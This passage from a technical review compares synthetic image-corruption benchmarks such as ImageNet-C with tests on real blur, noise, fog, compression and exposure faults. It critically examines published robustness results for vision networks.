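Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, tested simple and realistic corruptions on the same networks, which label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area, averaged over the categories. Kamann and Rother considered the ImageNet-C corruptions unrealistic, so they added blur from a simulated lens and a noise model that works on linear light values, varies brightness and colour separately, and adds more noise in dark areas. The table shows six of their twelve networks, all trained on clean images. The noise scores average the three mildest severities.

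| Network | Clean | Gaussian noise | Realistic noise | Defocus blur | Simulated lens blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 72.0 | 6.4 | 26.9 | 49.0 | 70.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.1 | 13.2 | 39.9 | 56.3 | 75.2 |
| Xception-71 | 78.6 | 14.9 | 50.2 | 60.9 | 76.4 |
| DilatedNet | 68.6 | 15.6 | 35.4 | 36.3 | 61.1 |
| PSPNet | 78.8 | 11.0 | 32.4 | 53.2 | 76.9 |
| GSCNN | 80.9 | 5.5 | 29.7 | 58.4 | 80.3 |

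Every network does much better on the realistic noise. But Kamann and Rother did not match the two kinds of noise in strength, so the gap may come from strength rather than realism.

The simple Gaussian formula exaggerated the damage but mostly identified the more robust networks. Across the twelve networks, the published scores give a rank correlation of 0.82 between Gaussian and realistic noise. DilatedNet is the main exception, ranking second on Gaussian noise and sixth on realistic noise.

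Realistic noise can cause a classifier to make mistakes. *Dirty Pixels* (Diamond, Sitzmann and colleagues, 2017) shows a picture of jelly beans with noise typical of low light, which the classifier Inception-v4 labelled as a library. After a standard denoising program was applied, the classifier labelled the picture as a vending machine. This is only one example, but it illustrates that an image can look cleaner and still be hard to classify.

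### Starting from raw images

Rerunning a camera's software on raw sensor data is a more faithful way to imitate a camera fault. *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* (Oala, Aversa and colleagues, 2022) defines an image as physically faithful if some version of the camera software could have produced it from a raw recording. A finished picture with noise added may not meet this definition.

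Oala and colleagues made 1,488 raw recordings, some of blood cells under a microscope and some from a drone, and ran each through twelve versions of image-processing software. The versions combined three demosaicing methods, two sharpening methods and two denoising methods, which gave 17,856 finished images. The researchers then trained a network on the images from one version and tested it on images from all twelve. The recordings and the network's settings stayed the same, so a change in score has to come from the software. A hospital could use this design to check whether a classifier would still work with another laboratory's microscope software, without needing that laboratory's microscope. However, the design leaves out differences in lenses and sensors, as the researchers acknowledge.

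RAW-Bench, the benchmark in *RAW-Adapter* (2025), applies darkness, weather, blur, sensor noise and sensor damage to raw images, before the software processes them. It has one set for detecting objects and another for labelling pixels. It leaves out software faults such as a wrong white balance, whereas Oala and colleagues vary the software itself.

Neither method applies directly to ImageNet, because its photographs came from the web as already processed files. *Rawgment* describes a workaround in which a program reverses the camera's software to estimate the raw data, changes the light level, adds sensor noise and runs the software forwards again. Most such methods treat the original photograph as free of noise, but *Rawgment* accounts for the noise already there so that the total amount is correct. Oala and colleagues point out that the estimate of the raw data can't be exact, because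 the camera's software discards information.

### Defocus, lens faults and motion

ImageNet-C's defocus program replaces each pixel with an average over a disc around it. The disc has a radius of 3, 4, 6, 8 or 10 pixels and is the same everywhere in the picture and for all three colours.

In a real camera, the size of the disc depends on distance. For a lens of focal length $f$ with an opening of diameter $D$, focused at distance $d_f$, a point at distance $d$ spreads into a disc on the sensor of diameter

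$$D \cdot \frac{|d - d_f|}{d} \cdot \frac{f}{d_f - f}$$

The blur disc has zero width for a point at the focus distance. Suppose a camera with a 50 mm lens, a 25 mm opening and a sensor 36 mm wide focuses at one metre, but the subject stands at two. The disc is $25 \times 0.5 \times 50/950 \approx 0.66$ mm wide, or about 4 pixels after the picture is shrunk to 224 pixels wide. The mildest disc in ImageNet-C is about 7 pixels wide and the strongest about 21, so even a bad focusing mistake with a wide lens opening causes less blur than severity 1. Cropping the picture tightly around the subject would enlarge the blur.

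Real blur also varies with colour and position in the frame. A lens usually gives a sharper image in the centre than at the edges, and it bends red, green and blue light by slightly different amounts. Lens faults rarely spread a point into an even disc. Coma, for example, spreads it into a shape like a comet's tail, and astigmatism stretches it in one direction.

Real motion blur also differs from ImageNet-C's version, which smears the whole picture by the same amount along a straight line at a random angle. When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects smear more than distant ones, and a shaking hand moves the camera along a curved path. These differences probably affect network performance, because Vasiljevic and colleagues found that a network's tolerance of one blur shape carries over only partly to another.

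### A benchmark of lens faults

Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, tested whether the shape of a blur matters when its strength stays the same. Their benchmark, OpticsBench, calculates how a faulty lens would spread a point of light in each colour. Its four corruptions are astigmatism, coma, trefoil (a three-pointed shape), and defocus combined with spherical aberration. Müller and colleagues adjusted each blur to remove about as much detail from test charts as ImageNet-C's disc-shaped blur of the same severity. They then tested 70 networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with these blurs applied.

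The networks ranked differently on lens blur and on disc blur. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) averaged 0.276, so only about 64% of pairs of networks ranked in the same order on both, compared with 50% by chance. Müller and colleagues conclude that disc blur represents real lens faults poorly.

This figure is surprisingly low, because the 70 networks range from small phone models to large vision transformers, and differences in general accuracy alone should produce some agreement. The same paper reports much closer agreement for five networks with ordinary training on 100 ImageNet categories. At severity 3, the ranking of these networks under each of the four lens blurs matches their ranking under the disc, except for one swapped pair of neighbours. Vision transformers were also consistently among the top five of the 70. The shape of the blur probably changes the order of similar networks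 more than it changes which networks do well overall.

Training on lens blur gives stronger evidence that the blur's shape matters. Müller and colleagues trained the five networks on 100 categories with lens blurs mixed into the training images. ResNeXt-50 gained about 23 points on the four lens blurs and 17 on the disc, which was not in its training, so about three-quarters of the gain carried over to the unfamiliar shape. The other four networks also almost always gained least on the disc. The training raised ResNeXt-50's average accuracy on the nineteen ImageNet-C corruptions by 6.8 points, but did not help with contrast or JPEG compression.

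The blur in OpticsBench has a more realistic shape and colour than a disc, but it is the same across the whole image and ignores distance. OpticsBench also mostly tests lens faults separately, whereas real lenses combine several. Müller and colleagues say that blur over a whole real photograph would be milder than at these severities, although a small distant object, such as a pedestrian in a street scene, could be this blurred.

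Kamann and Rother used a lens-design program to simulate blur that grows towards the edges of the frame. Most of their networks lost only about 2 points on it, while Xception-71 lost almost 18 on ImageNet-C's disc blur. The simulated lens blur is closer to what a camera on a car would produce, but it is so mild that it hardly tests robustness. Across the twelve networks, lens-blur scores have a rank correlation of 0.96 with clean scores and 0.78 with disc-blur scores. A researcher choosing a network for a car with a good lens could therefore use the clean scores. The lens-blur scores would be little help in predicting which network performs best when the camera is badly out of focus.

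### Fog, frost and brightness

The standard physical model of fog is

$$I = J t + A(1 - t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

where $J$ is the colour of an object in clear air, $A$ is the colour of the fog, and $t$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. This share falls with the distance $d$, and faster in thicker fog, which has a larger $\beta$.

The ImageNet-C program starts from a random cloudy pattern $p$ with values from 0 to 1. It multiplies the pattern by a strength $c$, adds it to the picture $x$, and rescales the result. For a picture whose brightest value is 1, this gives

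$$I = \frac{x + c\,p}{1 + c} = x t + p(1 - t), \qquad t = \frac{1}{1+c}$$

This is the physical formula with two changes. The share of light $t$ no longer depends on distance, and the fog's colour varies randomly across the picture instead of being constant. The strength $c$ is 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2.5 and 3 at severities 1 to 5, so $t$ falls from 0.40 to 0.25. Severities 3 and 4 have the same $t$ and differ only in the roughness of the pattern.

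These values correspond to extremely thick fog. Weather services define visibility roughly as the distance at which 5% of the light gets through, which is about $3/\beta$. For a dog five metres away, $t = 0.40$ implies a visibility of about 16 metres and $t = 0.25$ about 11 metres. In fog with 150 metres of visibility, about 90% of the light from the dog reaches the camera, compared with 14% of the light from a house 100 metres away.

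Real fog hides the background long before it hides a nearby subject, while ImageNet-C fog hides both equally. A network that relies on backgrounds could therefore do better on ImageNet-C fog than in real fog, though none of these studies tested this. The difference between the formulas is smaller for photographs of distant objects, such as ships or mountains, because everything of interest is about equally far away.

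The frost corruption adds a random crop from one of five stored frost pictures to a slightly darkened copy of the image. The frost on all 50,000 test photographs therefore comes from the same five pictures, so it varies much less than frost on real windows.

The brightness program adds 0.1 to 0.5 to the brightness of every pixel. A longer exposure instead multiplies the light reaching the sensor, and the camera's tone curve then compresses the change. Doubling the exposure would move the dark pixel in the noise example from 0.17 to 0.23 and the bright one from 0.73 to 1. The program moves them to 0.47 and 1 at severity 3. The program therefore washes out shadows that a real overexposure would leave fairly dark.

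### Compression

ImageNet-C saves the shrunken picture once as a JPEG file at quality 25, 18, 15, 10 or 7, on a scale that goes up to 100. Cameras and websites normally use much higher settings. *A Perspective on Deep Vision Performance with Standard Image and Video Codecs* (2024) measured the effect of JPEG compression on a ResNet-50 with 79.0% accuracy on ordinary images. Accuracy fell by 1.9% at quality 90 and by 3.1% at quality 80. The drop was severe at qualities below 20, which include four of the five ImageNet-C settings.

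The order of shrinking and compression also matters. JPEG compresses a picture in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and at low quality the edges of the blocks become visible. A picture 224 pixels wide has 28 blocks across. If a camera compresses a photograph 2,240 pixels wide and a researcher then shrinks it to 224, each block ends up smaller than one pixel, and most of the visible damage averages away. Compression after shrinking, as in ImageNet-C, better imitates thumbnails and pictures that people save and share again at a small size. Those pictures often go through several rounds of cropping, rescaling and compression, which leave overlapping grids of blocks, while ImageNet-C has only one round.

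Newer file formats such as WebP, HEIF and AVIF use methods from video compression and damage pictures in other ways, which no ImageNet-C corruption imitates. At the same quality, WebP files are about 30% smaller than JPEG files and AVIF files are about half the size, according to *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026).

*Are Visual Recognition Models Robust to Image Compression?* (2023) tested a classifier that was 81% accurate on the original images, which took up 5.2 bits per pixel. Compressing the images to 0.1 bits per pixel with BPG, a format closely related to HEIF, lowered accuracy to 59.5%, and fine-tuning on compressed images raised it to 73%. Fine-tuning recovered about 63% of the loss, so most of the loss came from unfamiliar compression artifacts rather than missing information. A network that has learned to tolerate JPEG blocks could still do badly on another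 format.

The most harmful compression format depends on the task. Of the formats tested, BPG lowered the classifier's accuracy the least but did the most damage to a segmentation network, which labels every pixel. One format may therefore be a fair substitute for another in classification but not in other tasks.

### 3D Common Corruptions

*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) is the most complete attempt to make ImageNet-C's corruptions more physically realistic. Most of its twenty corruptions use the distance from the camera to each point in the scene.

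- For defocus, the program divides the scene into layers by distance, keeps one layer sharp, and blurs the others according to their distance from it.
- For camera motion, it renders the scene from a series of viewpoints along a path and combines the views, so that nearby objects smear more.
- For fog, it uses the physical formula above, with the real distances.
- For video compression, it makes a short video from one picture, compresses it with the H.265 format, and keeps a single frame.
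- For low light, it darkens the picture and adds noise with both a light-dependent and a constant part. Unlike real sensor noise, this noise still enters a finished picture.

Other corruptions add a flash, cast shadows or move the camera so that one object hides another. ImageNet has no distance measurements, so Kar and colleagues estimated distances in its pictures with MiDaS, a network built for that purpose. They checked this on 1,280 images of indoor scenes with known distances. A network's errors on corruptions based on the estimated distances had a correlation of 0.79 with its errors on corruptions based on the true ones.

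For a fair comparison, the strength of each corruption that has an ImageNet-C counterpart was set so that both versions had the same average structural similarity to the clean image. This matches the average damage but not where in the image it occurs. A program that keeps the subject sharp has to blur the background more heavily to reach the same average.

Kar and colleagues had few labelled photographs with real faults, so they tested the realism of their distance-based blur against Adobe After Effects, commercial software for realistic visual effects. They blurred the background or foreground of 200 images with each method and measured the errors of a network that estimates which way each surface in a scene faces. The errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80, and the correlation was clearly weaker for ImageNet-C's defocus blur. The distance-based blur is therefore closer to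 the After Effects simulation, but this test didn't compare it with real photographs.

They then trained the surface network on the corruptions. The table gives the network's errors, so lower is better. The last column is the average error in degrees on OASIS, a set of ordinary photographs from the internet. The other columns use a different scale.

| Training | ImageNet-C-style corruptions | 3D corruptions | After Effects blur | Ordinary photographs |
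|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corruptions | 6.43 | 6.13 | 7.84 | 24.42 |
| ImageNet-C-style | 5.78 | 5.94 | 6.50 | 23.67 |
| ImageNet-C-style and 3D | 5.32 | 5.42 | 4.94 | 24.65 |

Training on the simple corruptions lowered the error by 0.65 on those corruptions but by only 0.19 on the 3D ones. It still lowered the error on the After Effects blur by 17%, so unrealistic corruptions gave some protection against a realistic one. Adding the 3D corruptions reduced that error by another 24%. Much of this extra gain is unsurprising, because the 3D training included distance-based blur, which the After Effects images test. On ordinary photographs, the error rose slightly with the extra training, but this means little because, according to Kar and colleagues, the results there vary a lot.

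ImageNet-3DCC applies part of the 3D Common Corruptions collection to the ImageNet validation images. The robust networks from the public leaderboards followed the same general trends on it as on ImageNet-C, but some comparisons between methods changed. ANT, which trains on noise, has a better mCE than AugMix on ImageNet-C, but the two are about equal on ImageNet-3DCC. Adding AugMix to DeepAugment also helped much more on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-3DCC.

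ANT also lost its lead over AugMix on ImageNet-C-bar, for which Mintun and colleagues chose corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, whether or not they were realistic. Because ANT lost its lead on these strange patterns as well as on physically simulated corruptions, overfitting to the noise corruptions explains its lead on ImageNet-C better than that benchmark's lack of realism does.

### When realism changes a comparison

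A corruption that looks wrong can still rank networks correctly if it harms the same networks as the real fault does. Gaussian noise and sensor noise both spoil fine detail, even though sensor noise varies in strength with brightness and its errors spread between neighbouring pixels. A network that can recognise objects without fine detail should do well on both, which would explain why Kamann and Rother's two noise tests mostly agree.

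Realism matters more when the formula and the real fault remove different visual clues. For example, uniform defocus blurs a subject that a real camera might have kept sharp, and uniform fog leaves a background visible that real fog would have hidden. Realism also matters more when researchers train on the corruption, because a network can adapt to the details of the formula. In the lens-blur experiment, the networks almost always improved least on disc-shaped blur, the one blur missing from their training.

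A realistic corruption can also give a misleading ranking of networks. Kamann and Rother's lens blur did so because it was too mild to separate robust networks from merely accurate ones. A precise simulation of one camera or scene can also mislead if the results are treated as general. Noise that matches a particular phone sensor may be a poor guide to performance on a security camera with different software, and the simple Gaussian formula could be a better compromise between the two cameras.

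Comparing synthetic corruptions with physical ones also doesn't show how often each fault occurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich defined corruption robustness as accuracy averaged over corruptions according to their real-world frequency. Their benchmark gives each of the fifteen corruptions and each severity the same number of images, because nobody had measured those frequencies. Even with perfect formulas, the average could therefore favour a network that is less accurate when corruptions are weighted by how often they occur.

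Suppose network A gets 70% right under noise and 50% under fog, and network B gets 50% and 66%. With equal weights, A averages 60% and B 58%. For a harbour camera where fog is nine times as common as noise, A averages 52% and B 64%. The formulas for fog and noise can come from physics, but the weights have to come from records of the conditions at the camera. Testing whether the networks' scores on the formulas match their scores on real foggy and noisy photographs requires labelled photographs of both kinds.

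## Tests on photographs with real blur, weather and exposure faults

The ideal test of a real degradation would use two photographs of the same subject, one good and one blurred, foggy or badly exposed, so that only the picture quality differed. Such pairs are rare because people seldom take a bad version of a photograph on purpose. Researchers have instead collected photographs that were already blurry, used pictures of streets in bad weather, re-photographed ImageNet pictures under controlled light, and labelled pictures taken by blind people. The resulting test sets all differ from ordinary test images in more than picture quality.

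### Blurry photographs from Flickr

Hendrycks and colleagues, who introduced DeepAugment, collected 1,000 real blurry photographs from 100 ImageNet categories by searching Flickr for each category's name and the word "blurry". They compared each network's error on these photographs with its average error on ImageNet-C's four blurs. The table gives errors in percent and gains over the plain network in percentage points.

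| Network | ImageNet-C blurs | Gain | Real blurry photographs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 65 | – | 58.7 | – |
| Speckle noise training | 62 | 3 | 56.9 | 1.8 |
| Style transfer | 61 | 4 | 56.7 | 2.0 |
| Pretraining on a larger ImageNet collection | 59 | 6 | 54.8 | 3.9 |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 58 | 7 | 54.3 | 4.4 |
| DeepAugment | 55 | 10 | 54.2 | 4.5 |
| AugMix | 54 | 11 | 54.4 | 4.3 |
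| DeepAugment + AugMix | 45 | 20 | 51.7 | 7.0 |
| Adversarial training | 74 | −9 | 71.6 | −12.9 |

Hendrycks and colleagues tested ten networks on synthetic and real blurs. Every method that lowered the error on the synthetic blurs also lowered it on the real ones, and adversarial training raised both. The published errors on the two kinds of blur have a correlation of 0.87 across the networks. They concluded that results on ImageNet-C's simulated corruptions track results on real ones.

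The gains shrink on real photographs, though. AugMix, DeepAugment and the two combined keep 35 to 45% of their gain, while the larger network and the extra training data keep about 65%. AugMix beats ResNet-152 by four points on the synthetic blurs but ties with it on the real ones. A researcher comparing the two on ImageNet-C's blurs would therefore overrate AugMix, although it does help.

The smallest gains, of about two points, could be luck. With 1,000 photographs, chance can move an error rate by about three points, although comparisons between networks are more precise than that because every network was tested on the same photographs. The paper also has a mistake in its ResNet-152 row, where the errors on the four separate blurs do not average to 58. Those four numbers match the AlexNet-adjusted scores that the paper gives for the same network, so the average is probably right.

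The photographs have no sharp versions, so no one can tell how much of the plain network's 58.7% error comes from blur and how much from clutter, dim light or an odd angle. They also come from people who noticed the blur, mentioned it and posted the picture anyway, so the set probably favours strong or deliberate blur over the slight softness of a hurried phone picture. The set covers only blur, so it provides no evidence about noise, weather or compression.

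Hendrycks and colleagues also tested a change of camera. They trained networks to recognise 20 types of business from 200,000 Google StreetView pictures of shopfronts taken with a newer camera system, and tested them on pictures from an older one. A plain ResNet-50's error rose only from 27.2% to 28.6%. AugMix lowered the error by 0.6 points on both cameras, while DeepAugment, style transfer and speckle noise raised it on both. Real changes of equipment can therefore be too mild for robustness to corruption to matter, and a method designed for heavy corruption can then reduce accuracy.

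### A proposed explanation for the conflicting results

In their survey of 204 networks, Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness to synthetic corruptions is at most a weak predictor of robustness to new photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues presented the blurry Flickr photographs as evidence against this. But Taori and colleagues' photographs were not selected for poor quality, so training that helps with blur could easily improve results on the Flickr photographs and not on theirs.

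Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness carries over from a synthetic corruption to a real one if the two are perceptually similar, meaning that they change a network's features in similar ways, and probably doesn't if they are dissimilar. This could explain both results, since the two groups used different synthetic corruptions and different photographs, and the similarity between the synthetic and real sets may have differed.

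Mintun and colleagues did not study real corruptions, so this explanation was a hypothesis. A direct test would measure the feature-space distance from each method's training images to a set of damaged photographs, then check whether methods with closer training images gain more. Researchers would need to measure the distances before looking at the scores, because it is easy to call two sets dissimilar once a gain has failed to carry over. Mintun and colleagues' distance measure also needs an undamaged original of every picture, which the Flickr photographs lack. The later studies of street scenes, re-photographed pictures and blind people's photographs compare scores, not distances, so they test the explanation only indirectly.

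### Streets in snow, fog and darkness

Agnihotri and colleagues compared how synthetic and real bad weather affect networks that label every pixel of a street scene. All the networks were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken in ordinary weather, mostly in German cities. The researchers applied the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions to the Cityscapes validation photographs at severity 3, because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong for this task. They then tested the same networks on ACDC, which contains street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

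The table shows how closely the networks' scores on a synthetic corruption follow their scores in real conditions.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all fifteen | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones when comparing networks, except in particular conditions. A network's worst score among the fifteen corruptions predicted its ACDC score slightly better than its average score did.

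These raw scores also reflect how well a network labels streets in general. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark of 76 segmentation networks, reports a strong positive correlation between a network's score on ordinary pictures and its worst score under corruption. Much of the 0.759 could therefore come from general quality. Subtracting the score predicted from each network's fair-weather performance, as in effective robustness, would show how much remains.

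Models that are better overall tend to do better on both synthetic and real faults. This raises all the correlations, so the low ones are more informative than the high ones. Synthetic and real fog are supposed to be the same fault, yet their correlation is only 0.349. The paper lists 26 combinations of network design and feature extractor trained on Cityscapes. With that many, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.04 to 0.65 for fog and 0.72 to 0.94 for snow, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

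The synthetic fog program ignores distance, which matters a lot in street scenes, where the road runs from a few metres away to the horizon. Networks' scores on synthetic frost, a semi-transparent overlay, followed their scores in real fog much more closely than their scores on synthetic fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that synthetic frost and real fog affect the networks in moderately similar ways. This fits Mintun and colleagues' explanation that a corruption's effect on the network matters, not its name. Snow fits less neatly because synthetic snow looks quite different from real snow to a person, though both could still change a network's features in similar ways.

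The weak correlation for night is unsurprising because ImageNet-C has no real counterpart to night driving. Its brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, and none of its fifteen corruptions darkens a whole picture and adds noise and the glare of street lamps.

ACDC's photographs show different streets from the Cityscapes validation pictures. A network's score on ACDC depends on unfamiliar buildings, road markings and cameras as well as on the weather. Wet roads and snow-covered pavements change the scene itself, so part of the drop in score would remain even if the picture were clear.

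### Re-photographing the same pictures

The closest approach to changing only the picture quality is to photograph one image many times with different camera settings. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, did this with 2,000 pictures from TinyImageNet. They displayed each picture on a large screen in a darkened room and photographed it with the ceiling lamps on and off. They varied three settings:

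- **ISO**, the sensor's sensitivity to light, which adds noise when it is high.
- **Shutter speed**, which controls how long light reaches the sensor.
- **Aperture**, the size of the lens opening.

ImageNet-ES has 202,000 photographs, including five shots of each original picture taken with the camera's automatic exposure. Half of the original pictures are for training and tuning. The other half are for testing and were photographed with 27 manual combinations of settings.

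Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, repeated the procedure with printed banners, which reflect light instead of emitting it. Their set, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has 192,000 photographs of 1,000 pictures under six lighting arrangements. The table gives accuracy in percent on both sets, where "Manual" is the average over the 27 combinations of settings.

| Network | Original pictures | Screen, automatic | Screen, manual | Prints, automatic | Prints, manual |
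|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 50.4 | 17.6 | 12.0 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment + AugMix | 87.0 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 36.2 | 23.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 87.8 | 41.1 | 54.3 | 21.9 | 14.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.2 | 51.8 | 58.3 | 21.8 | 14.0 |
| OpenCLIP, huge | 94.9 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 45.5 | 29.3 |
| DINOv2, giant | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 62.8 | 35.3 |

The ResNet-50 with the best ImageNet-C score is 11 to 21 points more accurate than the plain ResNet-50 in every column, although the two are almost equally accurate on the original pictures. This is good evidence that a gain on ImageNet-C can come with a gain on real exposure faults. However, an EfficientNet-B0 with ordinary training does nearly as well as the stronger ResNet-50 on the screen photographs, and the two differ clearly only on the prints.

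The cause of the gain is also uncertain. Both papers list this ResNet-50 as pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection, so the extra data might explain part of the gain. But the listing may be a mistake, because the weights come from Hendrycks and colleagues, who report one network pretrained on the larger collection and a separate one trained with the two augmentations.

A more controlled experiment gave a different answer. For ImageNet-ES, Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in six ways on the 1,000 original pictures set aside for training. For three of the six, they replaced half of the training pictures with photographs of the screen, leaving out those too distorted to identify. The table gives accuracy in percent, with all three test sets restricted to the same pictures.

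| Training changes | Original pictures | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| The same, with colour changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| The same, with colour changes, DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Cropping, resizing and flipping, with screen photographs | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| The same, with colour changes | 85.8 | 51.4 | 54.5 |
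| The same, with colour changes, DeepAugment and AugMix | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Adding DeepAugment and AugMix to the colour changes raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points and lowered it on ImageNet-ES by 1.3 points. This looks like overfitting to the benchmark, and it contradicts the large gains of the published network, which trained with the augmentations for a full run. Here, an already trained network adjusted to them on only 1,000 pictures, which might be enough to learn to tolerate ImageNet-C's corruptions but too little for broader robustness. The two comparisons differ in too many ways to show whether this explanation is right. Training two networks from scratch, with and without the augmentations, would be a better test.

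Training on the screen photographs raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by 4 to 6 points. Baek and colleagues also report better robustness on ImageNet-C, but the changes in the three matching comparisons were +0.8, −0.3 and +0.5 points, which is at most a hint of improvement. Part of the gain on ImageNet-ES probably comes from adjustment to the studio, because the training and test photographs share a screen, a camera and a room. Testing the same six networks on the printed banners would show how much of the gain applies to exposure in general.

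### What the studio photographs change besides exposure

Photographing a picture on a screen can lower accuracy even when the exposure is good. With the single best manual setting, a plain ResNet-50 classified 80.1% of the screen photographs correctly, compared with 86.3% of the original files in the same study. The largest OpenCLIP network, trained on two billion web images, lost no accuracy. Some of the differences between networks on ImageNet-ES could therefore come from how well they tolerate screens, which often appear in web photographs.

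The averages also depend heavily on which settings the researchers included. Fast shutter speeds work well for a glowing screen but badly for a print, which only reflects the light in the room, so the manual settings beat automatic exposure on the screen and lose to it on the prints. The averages weight all 27 combinations equally, including many that no photographer would choose for that scene.

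Neither set tests much blur. The camera and the picture stay still, so a slow shutter adds light without smearing the image, and a flat picture has no near and far parts for a wide aperture to blur. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that photographing a screen leaves out the way light falls on solid objects. Prints only partly fix this because they are also flat.

Some of the photographs may also be so dark or bright that the subject is lost, and no training could help with those. The results for the prints suggest that this is only part of the problem. If a print counts as recognised when a network gets it right at any of the 27 settings, a plain ResNet-50 recognises 63.1% of the prints and the version trained with DeepAugment and AugMix recognises 80.2%. This measure is generous because it gives each network 27 attempts per print, but it shows that the augmented network can recognise many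 prints that the plain network gets wrong at every setting.

Changing the camera settings can improve accuracy as much as changing the network. Baek and colleagues took shots at different settings and used the one on which a plain ResNet-50 was most confident, which raised its accuracy on the prints from 17.6% with automatic exposure to 43.3%. The same selection raised the augmented ResNet-50 from 36.2% to 65.1%, so the two gains add up when a fixed camera can take several shots.

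Methods that adapt a network during testing were less dependable here than on ImageNet-C. Tent, which raises accuracy by many points in a short test on ImageNet-C, lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on automatically exposed screen photographs from 39.2% to 32.0%. On the prints, it raised accuracy from 13.1% to 16.0%.

In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether editing a finished photograph can make up for a bad exposure. With automatic exposure, CLIP's accuracy fell from 87.6% on the original pictures to 49.0% on the screen photographs and 37.7% on the prints. They ran seven adaptation methods that combine CLIP's answers for several altered copies of each photograph. Also changing the hue, saturation and brightness of those copies lowered all seven methods' accuracy by 0.3 to 8.1 points on the screen photographs and made almost no difference on the prints. Lightening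 a picture afterwards doesn't recover detail that the sensor never recorded. They altered only the test pictures, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on digital brightness changes would help.

Both studio sets are better than the Flickr photographs for testing Mintun and colleagues' explanation, because every photograph has its original file. A researcher could calculate how each exposure setting shifts a network's features and measure how far that shift is from the one an augmentation method produces. The accuracy of networks trained with different methods would then show whether a smaller distance predicts a larger gain on real photographs.

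### Photographs taken by blind people

Studio photographs have controlled faults, but they aren't taken for a practical purpose. *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) introduces VizWiz-Classification, a test set of 8,900 phone pictures that blind people had sent to remote helpers to learn what was in them. The pictures cover 200 ImageNet categories. An object was labeled as present only if at least two of three paid workers agreed. Over a third of the pictures show objects from more than one category, so an answer counts as correct if it names any of them.

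For 7,147 of the pictures, an earlier project had asked five people to mark faults such as blur or poor framing. A fault counts if at least two people marked it. Bafghi and Gurari tested 100 networks and measured how much accuracy fell, on average, on pictures with each fault compared with pictures marked as having none.

| Fault | Pictures | Average loss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Too dark | 287 | 5.3 |
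| Blur | 2,528 | 6.0 |
| Poor framing | 3,755 | 7.5 |
| Too bright | 320 | 11.1 |
| Rotated view | 1,112 | 14.6 |
| Subject obscured | 169 | 17.5 |

ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions include no counterpart to the two most harmful faults, an obscured subject and a rotated view, or to the most common one, poor framing. Laugros and colleagues had found that networks with good ImageNet-C scores often did worse than a plain network when a frame or a square hid part of the picture. The figures for dark, bright and obscured pictures come from a few hundred examples each, and Bafghi and Gurari warn against drawing conclusions from them. Many pictures also have several faults, so a loss listed under blur may partly come from bad framing.

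Bafghi and Gurari also compared scores on ImageNet-C and on the faulty pictures for 90 of the networks. On average, networks that scored ten points higher on ImageNet-C as a whole scored about 5.6 points higher on the faulty pictures. For blur alone, the increase was 4.2 points, or 42%, which is close to the share of their gain that AugMix and DeepAugment kept on the Flickr photographs. Networks with robustness methods did no better than the overall trend, whereas networks trained on more data beat it by 4.6 points. Bafghi and Gurari suspect that the robustness methods are over-optimised for synthetic corruptions.

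The evidence for that suspicion is weak. It relies on a single trend line fitted to 100 networks, 60 of which used a robustness method. Those 60 largely determine the line, so their average distance from it will be small whether or not the methods help. Many of the methods were forms of adversarial training, which often behaves differently from augmentation. Comparing the same network with and without AugMix on only the blurred pictures would be much more informative.

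Most of this set's difficulty comes from something other than picture quality. The networks were about 32 points less accurate on the pictures with no marked fault than on ImageNet's own pictures, and about 42 points less accurate on the faulty ones. The photographers could not see the scene, so even a sharp picture may show a cluttered table or an object at an unusual angle. A few very common categories also affect the results heavily, since one has 1,311 pictures and another only four.

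Comparing faultless with faulty pictures inside the set removes some of these problems. In that comparison, every network lost 6.7 to 12.8 points, and no group of networks was clearly better than the others. The faulty pictures still show different objects from the faultless ones. The faultless and faulty groups also overlap, because two people could mark a picture as faultless while two others marked a fault. The published counts imply that at least 1,995 of the 7,147 pictures are in both groups, so the real loss from poor quality is probably larger than the measured loss.
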